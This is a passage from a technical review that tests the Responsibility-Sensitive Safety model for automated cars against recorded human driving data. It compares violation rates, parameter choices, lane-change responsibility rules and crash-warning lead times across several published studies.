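where $a_r$ is the rear car's current acceleration. When both cars hold the same steady speed v, this reduces to v/2 + 1. Their table of results uses km/h, so the formula gives 51 metres at 100 km/h. After all that machinery, it is the half-speedometer rule plus one metre.

The formula has no physical derivation. It adds a squared speed to a speed and an acceleration, so the distance it gives depends on the units. With speeds in metres per second, the same 100 km/h would give 15 metres. The formula also leaves out response time and braking ability, so it gives the same distance for an alert driver with good brakes and a tired driver with poor ones. Ahn and Kim nevertheless count the smaller number of parameters as an advantage.

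For the comparison, they gave RSS a response time of one second, an acceleration of 4 m/s² and braking of 4.9 m/s² for both cars. In their table, the distance at 100 km/h is 60.8 metres under RSS and 51.0 metres under their learned formula. They conclude that RSS keeps cars further apart than necessary and so holds up traffic. They report that RSS distances were 10 to 30 metres longer than the recorded gaps, while distances from the learned formula were up to 10 metres longer.

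The difference between RSS and the learned formula is smaller than it looks. With their stated parameters, the RSS formula gives 54.1 metres, not 60.8, and most of the table is also about 6.7 metres too high. After this correction, the two formulas differ by only about 3 metres at equal speeds. Nearly half of the 54 metres comes from assuming that the rear car accelerates hard before it brakes. Without that assumption, RSS would require 28 metres, far less than the learned formula. *ScenePilot* also gives possible acceleration during the response time as one reason RSS can overestimate the distance needed in near misses. With Reimann's parameters, RSS would require 48 metres at this speed, which is also less cautious than the learned formula.

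A more basic problem is that Ahn and Kim fitted the learned formula to the gaps people actually leave, so it describes habit. The recording contains hardly any emergency stops, so it cannot test their claim that both formulas are safe, which they base on the absence of accidents. Their study does support the narrower finding that, with their parameters, many drivers in highD follow more closely than RSS allows. It does not report the share of drivers or frames in which this happens, and it cannot show how much distance those drivers needed.

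### Time gaps in SHRP 2

Headway statistics allow a rough check on these rates, because when two cars travel at the same speed, the safe distance between them can be expressed as a time gap. Beale and Ali report the share of miles driven at each time gap, in quarter-second steps, for SHRP 2, the American instrumented-car study. Their worked example covers two age groups on roads with a 65 mph (105 km/h) limit.

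| Time gap shorter than | Drivers aged 16–19 | Drivers aged 65–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 s | 25.4% | 11.4% |
| 1.5 s | 47.7% | 29.6% |
| 1.75 s | 56.0% | 38.3% |
| 2.0 s | 62.9% | 46.3% |

Reimann's values require 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h, which falls inside one of the published steps. If the miles are spread evenly across that step, about 54 per cent of the young drivers' miles and 37 per cent of the older drivers' are below 1.7 seconds. Hekmatnejad's parameters require 3.3 and 7.8 seconds, but the example stops at two seconds, so it shows only that the shares exceed 63 per cent for the young drivers and 46 per cent for the older ones. Readers can calculate the exact shares, and those for the age groups in between, from the full tables, which are public.

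These shares count only miles with a measured gap to a car ahead. The young drivers covered 315,000 miles on 65 mph roads, but the headway figures include only 78,000 of those miles. If the remaining miles had either a long gap or no car ahead, the drivers followed at less than 1.7 seconds for about 13 per cent of the total distance.

The two-second row is the best match for the US 101 replay, which also used a two-second threshold at equal speeds. The replay's 61 per cent lies within the SHRP 2 range of 46 to 63 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, since the replay counts rush-hour frames, SHRP 2 counts miles on faster roads, and closing speeds affect only the replay. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that NGSIM's measurement errors alone produced the high rate.

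### A threshold fitted to each driver

RSS applies one parameter set to everybody. Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, instead compared drivers with thresholds estimated from their own driving. The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula that traffic simulations use to decide how a car accelerates behind another. It contains a desired gap:

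$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the gap at a standstill, T the driver's preferred time gap, Δv the speed at which he is closing in, a his maximum acceleration and b his comfortable braking rate. The researchers chose the values that best reproduced each recorded drive. They then counted a moment as compliant if the driver kept at least the desired gap and the time gap T, and did not exceed his estimated desired speed.

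The data consist of 3,395 stretches of car-following filmed by two drones above the Dutch A2 motorway on an afternoon outside rush hour, and 136 stretches from 35 people in a driving simulator. Each stretch had to last at least 20 seconds with a time gap below 3 seconds. The drones recorded about 650 metres of road, so drivers averaging more than 117 km/h crossed it in under 20 seconds and were excluded.

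For the original model, median compliance was about 55 per cent of the time in the drone data and 65 per cent in the simulator. For IDM+, a variant designed to reproduce higher traffic capacity, it was only 38 and 50 per cent. Adjenughwure and colleagues suggest using the variant to simulate less safe drivers. But the same people drove in both cases, and much of the difference follows from the equations. The original model computes acceleration as

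$$a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where s is the actual gap and $v_0$ the desired speed. At a steady speed this must be zero, which makes s larger than s\*. For instance, a driver at 80 per cent of his desired speed settles 30 per cent further back than s\*. IDM+ separates the two terms and applies whichever gives the lower acceleration, so the same driver settles exactly at s\*. Any small variation then puts him below the threshold about half the time, before the other two conditions have excluded anything.

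Compliance rose to about 90 per cent when the researchers fitted the original model to keep drivers within the threshold as well as to match their gaps. The fitting achieved this mainly by raising the acceleration, a, and the comfortable braking, b, which typically reached the highest value allowed, 6 m/s². For a driver at 100 km/h who is closing in at 2 m/s, setting a to 1 m/s² and b to 2 m/s² adds 20 metres to the desired gap. Setting both to 6 m/s² adds less than 5 metres. The driver becomes compliant because the model now treats emergency braking as comfortable, which Adjenughwure and colleagues doubt it is.

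### Why the rates differ

| Study | Traffic | Threshold at equal speeds | Unit | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Lösch | US 101, rush hour | 2.0 s | Frames with a car within five safe distances | 61% |
| Althoff and Lösch | Lankershim Boulevard | 2.0 s | Same | 52% |
| Althoff and Lösch | US 101, rush hour | 0.3 s | Same | 1.1% |
| Althoff and Lösch | Lankershim Boulevard | 0.3 s | Same | 3.3% |
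| Maierhofer and colleagues | highD | 0.37 s at 100 km/h | Vehicles, at any moment | 37% |
| Reimann and colleagues | highD | 1.7 s at 100 km/h | Vehicle pairs, at any moment | 99,656 pairs, no rate |
| *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* | Waymo motion data | Its own distance rule | Drivers, at any moment | Under 50% |
| Beale and Ali | SHRP 2, 65 mph roads | 1.7 s | Miles with a measured gap | About 54% (ages 16–19), 37% (ages 65–69) |
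| Adjenughwure and colleagues | Dutch motorway and simulator | Fitted to each driver | Share of time, median drive | 10% to 62% |

The choice of parameters accounts for the largest difference in rates that can be isolated. Within each of the two NGSIM recordings, changing the response time alone lowers the rate from more than half to a few per cent. The cars and the way of counting stay the same, except for the limit on long gaps, which also changes. There is no official parameter set, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its own values as suggestions open for discussion.

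Traffic density probably matters too, but none of these studies varies density alone. US 101 and Lankershim Boulevard differ by nine percentage points at two seconds, but they also differ in speed, and only Lankershim has traffic lights. Althoff and Lösch cite earlier research in which drivers became more willing to follow at an unsafe distance as traffic grew denser. Li and Yang write that people adapt their time gaps to factors including density, the type of vehicle ahead and the road layout.

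Denser traffic would raise some rates of close following even if drivers' habits never changed. In the SHRP 2 example, young drivers had a measured gap for a quarter of their miles. If busier roads raised this to three quarters, the share of all miles driven closer than 1.7 seconds would rise from 13 to 41 per cent, while the share among miles with a measured gap would stay at 54 per cent. Slower traffic would lower the rate, at least for RSS, which requires a shorter time gap at lower speeds.

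Maierhofer's threshold is only slightly longer than 0.3 seconds, but 37 per cent of vehicles break it, compared with 1 to 3 per cent of frames in the NGSIM replay. The most likely reason for the gap is that one figure counts vehicles and the other counts frames. If every driver got too close for three seconds once every 45 seconds, 37 per cent of tracks of highD's median length would include a violation, but less than 7 per cent of frames would. Different speeds and the overtaking cars could account for the rest of the gap, but only a count by frame on the same highD vehicles could confirm this.

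## How often do drivers break the rules when changing lanes, in cities, or by braking too little?

A driver following another car usually controls the gap between them, but another driver can shorten that gap by changing lanes into it. Violation rates for lane changes therefore depend on which driver RSS holds responsible. They also depend on whether a study counts short gaps or failures to respond to them.

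### Who has to respond after a cut-in

Suppose two cars drive at 100 km/h in neighbouring lanes, one 30 metres ahead of the other. With Reimann's values, they would need 48 metres between them in a single lane, so the longitudinal distance is already too short. The situation is still safe because the cars are 1.8 metres apart laterally and need only 1.1 metres as long as neither drifts. Then the front car starts moving into the other lane at 0.8 m/s, a lane change that takes about four and a half seconds. The safe lateral distance grows to 2.3 metres, more than the 1.8 metres they started with. Both distances are now too short, so the follower is in a dangerous situation before the front car touches the lane marking.

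Under the definitions Hekmatnejad and colleagues use, drivers only have to respond laterally here, because the lateral distance became too short after the longitudinal distance did. The driver changing lanes must slow his sideways movement once the response time has passed, and the follower must not drift toward him. The follower does not have to slow down, but he must still avoid a crash if he can.

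This allocation has no time limit. If the other driver changes lanes anyway and the gap stays at 30 metres, the danger still dates from the cut-in, and the follower never has to brake in response. He has to brake only if the distance becomes safe for a moment and then too short again. For instance, if the front car pulls away to a safe 49 metres and the follower then closes to an unsafe 47, the longitudinal distance has become too short after the lateral distance did, so he must brake. The German traffic rule that Maierhofer and colleagues formalised instead gives the follower three seconds to restore the gap.

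### Lane changes that leave too little room

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, also put the duty on the driver who changes lanes. They turned German rules for dual carriageways into logical formulas and checked them on two merging sites from the INTERACTION recordings, one in Germany and one in China. Their lane-change rule requires a safe distance to the vehicle behind when a car crosses a lane boundary, and roughly one lane change in four broke it at each site. The same drivers were too close to the car ahead only about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China.

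The study takes its safe distance from earlier work on traffic law, with a response time of one second, so "one in four" is not an RSS rate. It probably isn't typical of motorways either, because INTERACTION focuses on dense traffic, and a driver whose lane is about to end cannot wait long for a better gap. Drivers broke the zipper rule, under which cars from two lanes merge alternately, less often. Only about 1 per cent of vehicles at the German site and just over 2 per cent at the Chinese one did so.

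The lane-change rule applies only for an instant, so its violation rate depends heavily on the denominator. Esterle and colleagues also calculated violations as a share of total recorded time, and by that measure the rate of unsafe lane changes is close to zero.

Reimann and colleagues replayed the highD recordings of motorway traffic to find out which manoeuvres lead to danger. They took their list of manoeuvres from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated cars in predefined scenarios. The standard describes 24 disturbances by other traffic, which combine three kinds of road section (main road, merge and exit), two actions by the car under test (keeping its lane or changing it), and four actions by another car (cutting in, leaving the lane, coming up from behind too fast, or driving too slowly in front). highD contains only main-road sections, which leaves eight disturbances,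 and the researchers skipped one that involves three cars.

The recordings contained 99,656 pairs of cars that were too close in both directions at some moment. To see what had caused the danger, the analysis included only the 32,398 pairs that had first been safe for at least 0.6 seconds. In the other two-thirds, the cars were already too close when they came into view, or had been safe for less than 0.6 seconds. A drone that films 420 metres of road therefore misses the start of most dangerous situations, and nobody can tell from its recording whether a cut-in or a tailgater created them. Also requiring the danger to last at least 0.6 seconds removed only 3,517 more pairs and left 28,881.

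| What happened before the danger | Pairs, out of 32,398 |
|---|---|
| A slower car in front, or a faster one behind, with both keeping their lanes | 21,941 |
| Another car cut in | 4,091 |
| A car moved into a lane with a faster car coming up behind | 3,188 |
| A car closed in on a slower one and also left the lane | 924 |
| Another car cut in while the first was leaving its lane | 291 |
| Both cars left the lane | 218 |

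The rows overlap because a slow car that cuts in can count both as a cut-in and as a slower car in front, and one lane change can appear twice, once from each driver's point of view. The "slower in front" and "faster behind" rows have identical counts, presumably because the researchers tried each car of a pair in both roles. So about two-thirds of the danger came from one car catching up with another while both kept their lanes. Dangerous cut-ins made up about an eighth.

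These counts use the definitions closest to the standard, which matched 74 per cent of the pairs. Looser definitions matched 96 per cent and raised the number of cut-ins to 9,364. This larger number includes cars that moved into a lane too close behind another car, so it is not a count of drivers who were cut off.

highD contains a little over 11,000 lane changes, so the 4,091 cut-ins correspond to more than a third of them. This is only a rough ratio, since one lane change can endanger two followers, and the cut-ins exclude trucks and pairs that were never safe beforehand. But it is of the same order as the quarter at the merging sites.

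Most of these cut-ins were not close to a collision. Reimann and colleagues compare their counts with an earlier search of highD, which found 7,219 cut-ins with a time gap below two seconds but only 144 with a time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) below four seconds. A driver who cuts in 25 metres ahead at nearly the same speed leaves too little room for emergency braking, but the cars would take a very long time to collide if both kept their speeds.

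### Overtaking

Drivers who overtake break the distance rule mostly at the start. With Reimann's values, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs 100 metres behind a truck at 80 km/h, so a driver who pulls out at 60 metres has already been too close for 3.6 seconds. When the driver moves back in, the faster vehicle is in front, so the formula requires no distance between the two and he can return as soon as he is clear of the truck's front bumper. The 924 pairs in which a driver closed in on a slower car and left the lane probably include many drivers who pulled out too late.

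A parameter set chosen for steady following can therefore give very different results in overtaking. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) studies this manoeuvre, and Reimann and colleagues cite it as an example of work on suitable parameter ranges.

### Checking whether drivers respond

To check responses as well as distances, Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed. An example is "from half a second after now, the car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder". A program can test such a statement on a recording and also calculate by how much it holds or fails. In outline, the rule on proper response is

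$$\Box\big((S \wedge \bigcirc \neg S) \rightarrow \bigcirc P\big)$$

Here □ means "at every moment", ○ means "at the next sample", S stands for a safe distance and P for the proper response. Whenever the distance is safe now but unsafe at the next sample, the proper response must begin at that sample. P contains the limits on acceleration and braking for both cars, which apply until the distance is safe again.

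The researchers tested two forms of the full version, which combines the longitudinal and lateral rules. In the stricter form, a driver must restore whichever distance became too short last. In the other, restoring either distance is enough, so a driver who is too close to a truck can end the danger by changing lanes. The second form seems closer to the purpose of RSS, since cars are in danger only when both distances are too short.

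On the 29 CommonRoad motorway scenarios, the stricter form gave 722 violations, or 5.9 per cent of the monitored cases, and the more lenient form gave 703. The extra rule for pairs already too close at the start added 780 violations in the stricter form and 689 in the more lenient one. The researchers report a total of 12.3 per cent, using the stricter counts. The more lenient counts would give 11.4 per cent.

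They also recorded which condition decided each violation. These are the counts for the more lenient form:

| Condition that failed | Became too close in view | Too close from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration no more than 3 m/s² | 445 | 327 |
| Sideways movement stopped | 36 | 351 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder | 184 | 3 |
| Rear car accelerates at no more than 5.5 m/s² | 18 | 7 |
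| Front car brakes at no more than 10 m/s² | 10 | 1 |
| Distance safe again | 10 | 0 |
| All violations | 703 | 689 |

Braking too little accounts for 184 of the 703 violations, or about 1.5 per cent of all monitored cases. Excessive sideways acceleration accounts for 445, but most of these are probably measurement noise. It seems unlikely that sudden swerving on a motorway was more than twice as common as braking too little. A smooth lane change of 3.6 metres in four and a half seconds reaches only about 1.1 m/s², whereas at ten samples a second, an independent error of little more than a centimetre in each position can produce an apparent acceleration of 3 m/s².

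The second column is even less informative about close following. When a pair is too close from the start, the recording doesn't show which distance became unsafe last, so the extra rule accepts either a longitudinal or a lateral response. A driver who is already tailgating when the recording begins can satisfy this rule without braking by keeping his position in the lane, because that counts as having stopped moving sideways. When a driver fails both responses, the program attributes the violation to the one he came closer to meeting, often the lateral one. The figure of 3 for weak braking therefore doesn't mean that only three drivers braked too little. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes also typically start out too close with these parameters, so the increase from 5.9 to 12.3 per cent may have little to do with tailgating.

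The percentages also don't show how reliably drivers respond when they should. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count pairs as compliant if they never became dangerous or if they became dangerous and responded properly. Suppose 200 following drivers had to brake hard and 184 of them, or 92 per cent, didn't. The overall violation rate would still be 1.5 per cent. The researchers mention that other software could separate the two groups. Until someone does this, their conclusion that most trajectories satisfy RSS reflects how seldom drivers have to respond more than how they behave when they do.

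### A cut-in that made the follower responsible

The researchers examine one cut-in in detail. It is the case mentioned earlier, in which the gap recovered once, then became too short again, and the follower failed to brake. Only two of the 43 vehicles in the scene changed lanes, and one of them moved in front of the follower at 4.5 seconds. The sideways distance was too short throughout, and the longitudinal distance was too short except in three samples between 5.4 and 5.8 seconds.

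The follower did not have to brake for the first 0.9 seconds, presumably because the danger began with the cut-in. Each time the cars briefly returned to safety and the gap then became too short again, the longitudinal distance was the last to fail, so the duty to brake passed to the follower. The program computes the largest shortfall in his response as 7, at 6.4 seconds. If this is in m/s², as the failed braking condition suggests, he was speeding up at 3 m/s² instead of braking at the required 4.

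If the gap had been slightly shorter throughout, those three samples would not have counted as safe. Neither danger threshold would then have existed, and the follower would have had no duty to brake. He would have been closer to the other car without breaking this rule. The researchers checked only the longitudinal response in this example, so it doesn't show whether the driver who changed lanes had already broken the lateral rule.

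### One busy scene with nine parameter sets

Hekmatnejad and colleagues then varied the parameters in one busy scenario, combining three response times with three sets of accelerations and braking rates. The paper gives the number of violations, and its slides, *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules for Automated Vehicles* by Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), add the percentages.

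| Longitudinal values in m/s² | ρ = 0.3 s | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: $a$ = 2.75, $b_{\min}$ = 6, $b_{\max}$ = 5 | 20 (0.5%) | 33 (0.8%) | 435 (11%) |
| Base: $a$ = 5.5, $b_{\min}$ = 4, $b_{\max}$ = 10 | 90 (2.3%) | 204 (5.2%) | 606 (15.5%) |
| Cautious: $a$ = 8.25, $b_{\min}$ = 2, $b_{\max}$ = 15 | 261 (6.7%) | 583 (15%) | 902 (23.1%) |

The lateral values change along with these. The percentages imply about 3,900 monitored cases in this scene, nearly a third of the total for all 29 scenarios. A few crowded scenes therefore strongly influence the overall rate.

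The number of violations rises 45-fold from the most lenient setting to the most cautious, but neither setting makes physical sense. In the lenient setting, the rear car brakes harder than the front car, which breaks the condition that Hasuo identified as necessary for the proof. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 100 km/h, so a driver could follow with almost no gap and still not count as too close. The fact that only 20 cases failed under this setting is therefore not evidence of careful driving.

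In the cautious row, the front car is assumed to be able to brake at 15 m/s², nearly twice what tyres can deliver on a good dry road. The base value of 10 m/s² is also above that limit. The rear car is assumed to accelerate at 8.25 m/s² for two seconds, going from 100 to 159 km/h, and then brake at only 2 m/s². Two cars at 100 km/h therefore need to be 536 metres apart lengthwise or 72 metres apart sideways. Almost every pair in the scene must have been too close from the first frame, yet 77 per cent of cases still passed, probably because a driver in such a pair can satisfy the rule just by keeping to his path.

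In the base row, violations rise from 90 at a response time of 0.3 seconds to 204 at 0.5 seconds and 606 at two seconds. The increase between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds is perhaps the most useful result in the table, since both response times are plausible for an automated car and the count more than doubles. The researchers report that most of the additional violations at two seconds come from pairs that were already too close at the start, because the safe distances are so long. They also report that the conditions on sideways movement fail most often. The jump to 606 is therefore not a count of drivers who braked too late.

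Because all the accelerations and braking rates change together, the test also cannot show which of them matters most. Hekmatnejad and colleagues argue from the results that regulators should set the parameters. The two odd rows suggest that regulators would have to check the values together, since 6 m/s² for the rear car and 5 m/s² for the front car each look reasonable on their own.

### City traffic

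In their urban study, Kurenkov and colleagues checked four collections of recordings (Lyft, nuPlan, Argoverse 2 and DeepUrban) against fixed limits, most of them based on German traffic law, rather than the RSS formula. They marked any road user who broke a limit as critical.

| Limit | Share of road users who broke it |
|---|---|
| Speed of no more than 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) | 0.84–6.34% |
| No crossing of solid lines | 0.04–1.76% |
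| Time to collision of at least 2 s | 0.00–0.42% |
| At least 1.5 m from pedestrians at a crossing | 0.00–0.12% |
| At least 1.5 m sideways from cyclists | 0.00–0.04% |

Urban drivers may still break RSS despite the low rates for time to collision. Two cars travelling 10 metres apart at a steady 50 km/h have no time to collision because they are not getting closer, so they pass the test. With Reimann's values, RSS would require 21 metres. The researchers measured the gap between vehicles but set no limit for it because they considered a short gap behind a stationary car harmless.

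Judging roughly from the medians, the typical driver in these recordings probably kept enough distance. The median speed was about 7 m/s. At that speed, two cars need a gap of 10 metres with Reimann's values, and the median gaps ranged from 18 to 30 metres. It is impossible to tell from medians how many drivers kept too little distance, especially as faster drivers need more room.

At most 0.04 per cent of road users came within 1.5 metres sideways of a cyclist, but that is a share of everyone in the recordings, including the many who never met one. When the researchers looked only at encounters within five metres, at least a quarter of the sideways distances were below 1.5 metres in every collection except Lyft. Some of these may be harmless, for instance when a cyclist rolls past a queue of waiting cars, because the legal minimum applies to overtaking.

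RSS has rules for right of way and for places where a driver cannot see far, but the replays described here did not test them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues encoded only the rules on following and cutting in, and chose scenarios without junctions. Esterle and colleagues left right of way for later work, even though they studied merging traffic. None of these studies gives an RSS violation rate for junctions, pedestrians or cyclists. INTERACTION and inD already contain hours of traffic at junctions, but a replay there would also need to establish who had priority and what each driver could see past parked cars and buildings. Positions and speeds alone don't show either.

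## Does the model flag crashes and near-crashes in time?

RSS counts every collision between road users as a dangerous situation, so a replay will flag practically every such crash at some moment, and a detection rate near 100 per cent is not evidence for the model. This does not apply to a car that slides off an empty road, because RSS only compares a vehicle with others. Replays are informative only if we measure how long before impact the flag appears and how many harmless moments the same parameter set flags.

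### From the flag to the impact

Suppose two cars drive at 100 km/h, 48.3 metres apart, which is exactly the safe longitudinal distance with Reimann's values. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking those values allow for. The gap shrinks immediately, so the danger threshold is the moment the braking begins. The front car stops after 3.5 seconds and 48.2 metres.

| What the follower does | Result |
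|---|---|
| Never brakes | Hits the front car after 3.5 s, at 100 km/h |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.6 s | Stops with 15.5 m to spare |
| Accelerates at 5 m/s² for 0.6 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Stops with nothing to spare |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 s | Hits the front car at 10.7 m/s (38 km/h) |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² after 1.5 s | Stops with 6.6 m to spare |

The flag comes early enough for a driver whose reactions match the parameter set. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² would have needed the flag at 57.7 metres, 9.5 metres sooner. A response time of 0.6 seconds suits an automated car, but when a replay uses it to judge human drivers, the flag comes too late for many of them to act on.

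If both cars have equally good brakes, the follower can wait at most his time gap, here 1.7 seconds, before braking. That is how long he takes to reach the point where the front car began braking, and from there he needs the same distance to stop. With Hekmatnejad's values, the flag appears at a gap of 92 metres, which gives him 3.3 seconds to start braking. If he never reacts, the impact comes 5.1 seconds after the front car starts braking, instead of 3.5 seconds with the shorter gap.

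A follower who starts further back gets no more warning. When the follower starts 60 metres back, the model with Reimann's values flags the pair 0.4 seconds after the front car starts to brake, and a follower who does nothing hits that car at 3.9 seconds. The flag and the impact both come later than they do at the shorter distance, but the warning time is still 3.5 seconds.

Lead time means very little when a follower is already too close. If he is 25 metres behind the front car, a time gap of 0.9 seconds, a replay flags him for as long as he stays there, perhaps ten minutes. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², he has 0.9 seconds to start braking just as hard. The flag had already been on for ten minutes and did not change when the front car braked, so it could not have signalled that he needed to brake at that moment.

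Lenient parameters can leave almost no useful warning time. With the mildest set that Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried, a driver at 100 km/h can follow at 5 metres without being flagged. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the flag appears after 0.13 seconds. The driver then has 0.05 seconds to start braking, because after 0.18 seconds even braking at 8 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash.

Some crashes also violate the formula's assumptions. If the front car hits an obstacle and stops instantly, a follower 48.3 metres behind who brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds hits it at 71 km/h, despite having kept the safe distance and responded properly.

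### Finding the last moment to act

To compare lead times across many recordings, researchers need a fixed point to measure from. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues use the moment when the collision becomes unavoidable. For each moment in a recording, their program takes the other vehicles' recorded movements and searches for a path, by braking or steering, that would let the car under test escape. If it finds none, the collision is unavoidable. The method assumes that the other vehicles would have moved the same way whatever the car did, which is reasonable for a second or two.

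An alarm that sounds when a crash becomes unavoidable is too late to prevent it, so Yan and colleagues also count some earlier moments as ones that should trigger the alarm. They tested three metrics on three simulated scenes. The first was time to collision, with an alarm when it fell below one second. The second, the PEGASUS Criticality Metric, calculates how hard a car must brake or steer if everyone else keeps their speed and heading. The third, MPrISM, assumes that another driver is trying to cause a crash.

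In a harmless overtaking manoeuvre, MPrISM gave a false alarm because it predicted that the overtaken car would swerve. In a cut-in that ended in a crash, time to collision failed because the other car was not yet in the same lane, and the PEGASUS metric failed because it predicted a gentler movement. All three metrics missed a crash in which two cars moved into the same lane from different sides. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* reports that, on a much larger set of simulated trips, MPrISM detected the largest share of dangerous moments and the PEGASUS metric was the most accurate overall.

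Neither comparison included RSS. Its assumptions are more pessimistic than those of time to collision but milder than those of MPrISM, because it allows for hard braking and sideways acceleration only up to a limit. RSS might well have done better than time to collision in the cut-in, because a sideways drift can trigger the flag before the other car crosses the lane marking. Whether the flag would have come before the crash became unavoidable depends on the lateral parameters. Reimann's values pass this test in the 100 km/h example, where the flag comes 1.7 seconds before braking at 8 m/s² stops being enough.

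### A close relative of RSS on real near-misses

Naturalistic near-misses provide a harder test. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) compared six risk measures on events from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which used instrumented cars in the United States. The study's database holds 60 crashes and 768 near-misses. The researchers kept only rear-end conflicts with complete data, a clear braking reaction and no steering, which left 84 near-misses and one crash. They classified 28 of these events as high risk and 57 as medium or low risk, based on how hard and how suddenly the driver had braked.

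RSS is not among the six measures, but the Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) is nearly the same thing. It starts from the distance

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_r\,\rho + \frac{v_r^2}{2\,b_{\text{comf}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

where $b_{\text{comf}}$ is the rear car's comfortable braking. This is the RSS formula without acceleration during the response time. A second, shorter distance assumes that the rear car brakes as hard as it can. PFS is 0 at or above the first distance, 1 at or below the second, and rises evenly in between.

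Lu and colleagues set the response time to 1 second, comfortable braking to 1 m/s² and the hardest braking to 6.8 m/s² for both cars. The low value for comfortable braking makes the first distance 357 metres at 100 km/h, but their alarm sounds only when PFS exceeds 0.9. When both cars travel at the same speed, it sounds at gaps below 61 metres at 100 km/h and below 22 metres at 50 km/h. With Reimann's values, RSS requires 48 and 21 metres, so PFS approximates RSS fairly well in town and is somewhat stricter on the motorway.

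| Measure | What it assumes of the front car | Lower-risk events flagged, out of 57 | Mean time from first flag to end of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Keeps its speed | 50 | 5.2 s |
| Probabilistic driving risk field | Accelerates or brakes at random | 50 | 6.7 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | Keeps its speed | 52 | 8.8 s |
| Critical fuzzy metric | Keeps its speed | 53 | 10.9 s |
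| PFS | Brakes as hard as it can | 54 | 14.6 s |
| Urgent-braking index (PICUD) | Brakes at 3.4 m/s², like the follower | 55 | 14.0 s |

Every measure caught all 28 high-risk events because the researchers had tuned them to do so. The two measures that assume the front car will brake, PFS and PICUD, gave the earliest warnings and flagged the most lower-risk events. RSS makes the same assumption, so it would probably perform similarly.

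The researchers measured the 14.6 seconds to the end of the recording, because a near-miss has no moment of impact. The database covers 10 seconds after each event, so part of the interval may fall after the danger had passed, and it should not be read as a warning time. Lu and colleagues use these times only to rank the measures.

The false alarms are also hard to interpret. Of the events that PFS flagged, 34 per cent were high-risk, compared with 33 per cent of the whole sample, so PFS hardly distinguished high-risk events from lower-risk ones. But the lower-risk events were still near-misses, and many drivers would have welcomed a warning. The sample contains no ordinary driving, so it cannot show how often PFS would give a warning in everyday traffic.

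One high-risk event clearly supports using a rule like RSS. Two cars were travelling fast, close together and at almost the same speed. Because the gap between them was barely closing, time to collision flagged the event only with a threshold of 4.5 seconds, well above the usual 1.5 to 3 seconds. The measure of necessary braking flagged it only with a threshold as low as 0.35 m/s², about the deceleration of a coasting car. A stopping-distance rule flags such a pair without special tuning because it calculates what would happen if the front car braked.

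Errors in the measured speed difference also affected PFS less than they affected time to collision. Lu and colleagues added random errors 2,310 times and recalculated a score that combines missed events and false alarms. The score changed by an average of 0.006 for PFS and 0.019 for time to collision. Part of this stability may reflect how indiscriminate PFS was, since it already flagged 82 of the 85 events.

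The choice of events limits the study more than the choice of measures does. The researchers dropped events without a clear braking reaction, which excludes the driver who most needs an early flag, one who looks at his phone and never brakes. They also judged risk by how drivers braked, so the same gap could count as high-risk with an inattentive driver and low-risk with an alert one.

The label "near-crash" is partly a matter of opinion. *Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems* (2021) calls the usual definition arbitrary because people label these events by hand after spotting a sudden manoeuvre. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* defends near-crashes of high and moderate severity as a practical substitute for crashes. On that view, the 28 high-risk events deserve more weight than the other 57.

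### What controllers with RSS did in Shanghai

The Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study has supplied a larger set of near-crashes. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, used its data to extract 6,146 scenarios in which one car followed another on a freeway. They classed 223 (3.6 per cent) as safety-critical events, all near-crashes, and the rest as normal. They then re-simulated the scenarios with a controller in place of the human follower.

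They ran two controllers, each once with the original RSS distance and once with a modified version. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that Adjenughwure and colleagues fitted to Dutch drivers. The other was model predictive control, which plans the car's acceleration several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The researchers considered the original distance too cautious. Their version assumes that during the response time the rear car keeps the acceleration it had a moment earlier, or zero if it was slowing down, rather than possibly accelerating as hard as it can. It also adds a small gap for when the cars are stationary. With Reimann's values, the first change alone would shorten the distance for a car at a steady 100 km/h from 48 to 33 metres. The shorter distance is acceptable for a controller, which sets the car's acceleration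 itself, but it leaves no allowance for a human driver who presses the accelerator just before the front car brakes.

The assumed acceleration could now change from one moment to the next, and the required distance could change with it. This sometimes made the controllers' acceleration unstable, so the researchers had to modify both controllers as well. In the normal scenarios, the modified controllers drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and kept shorter gaps than the originals.

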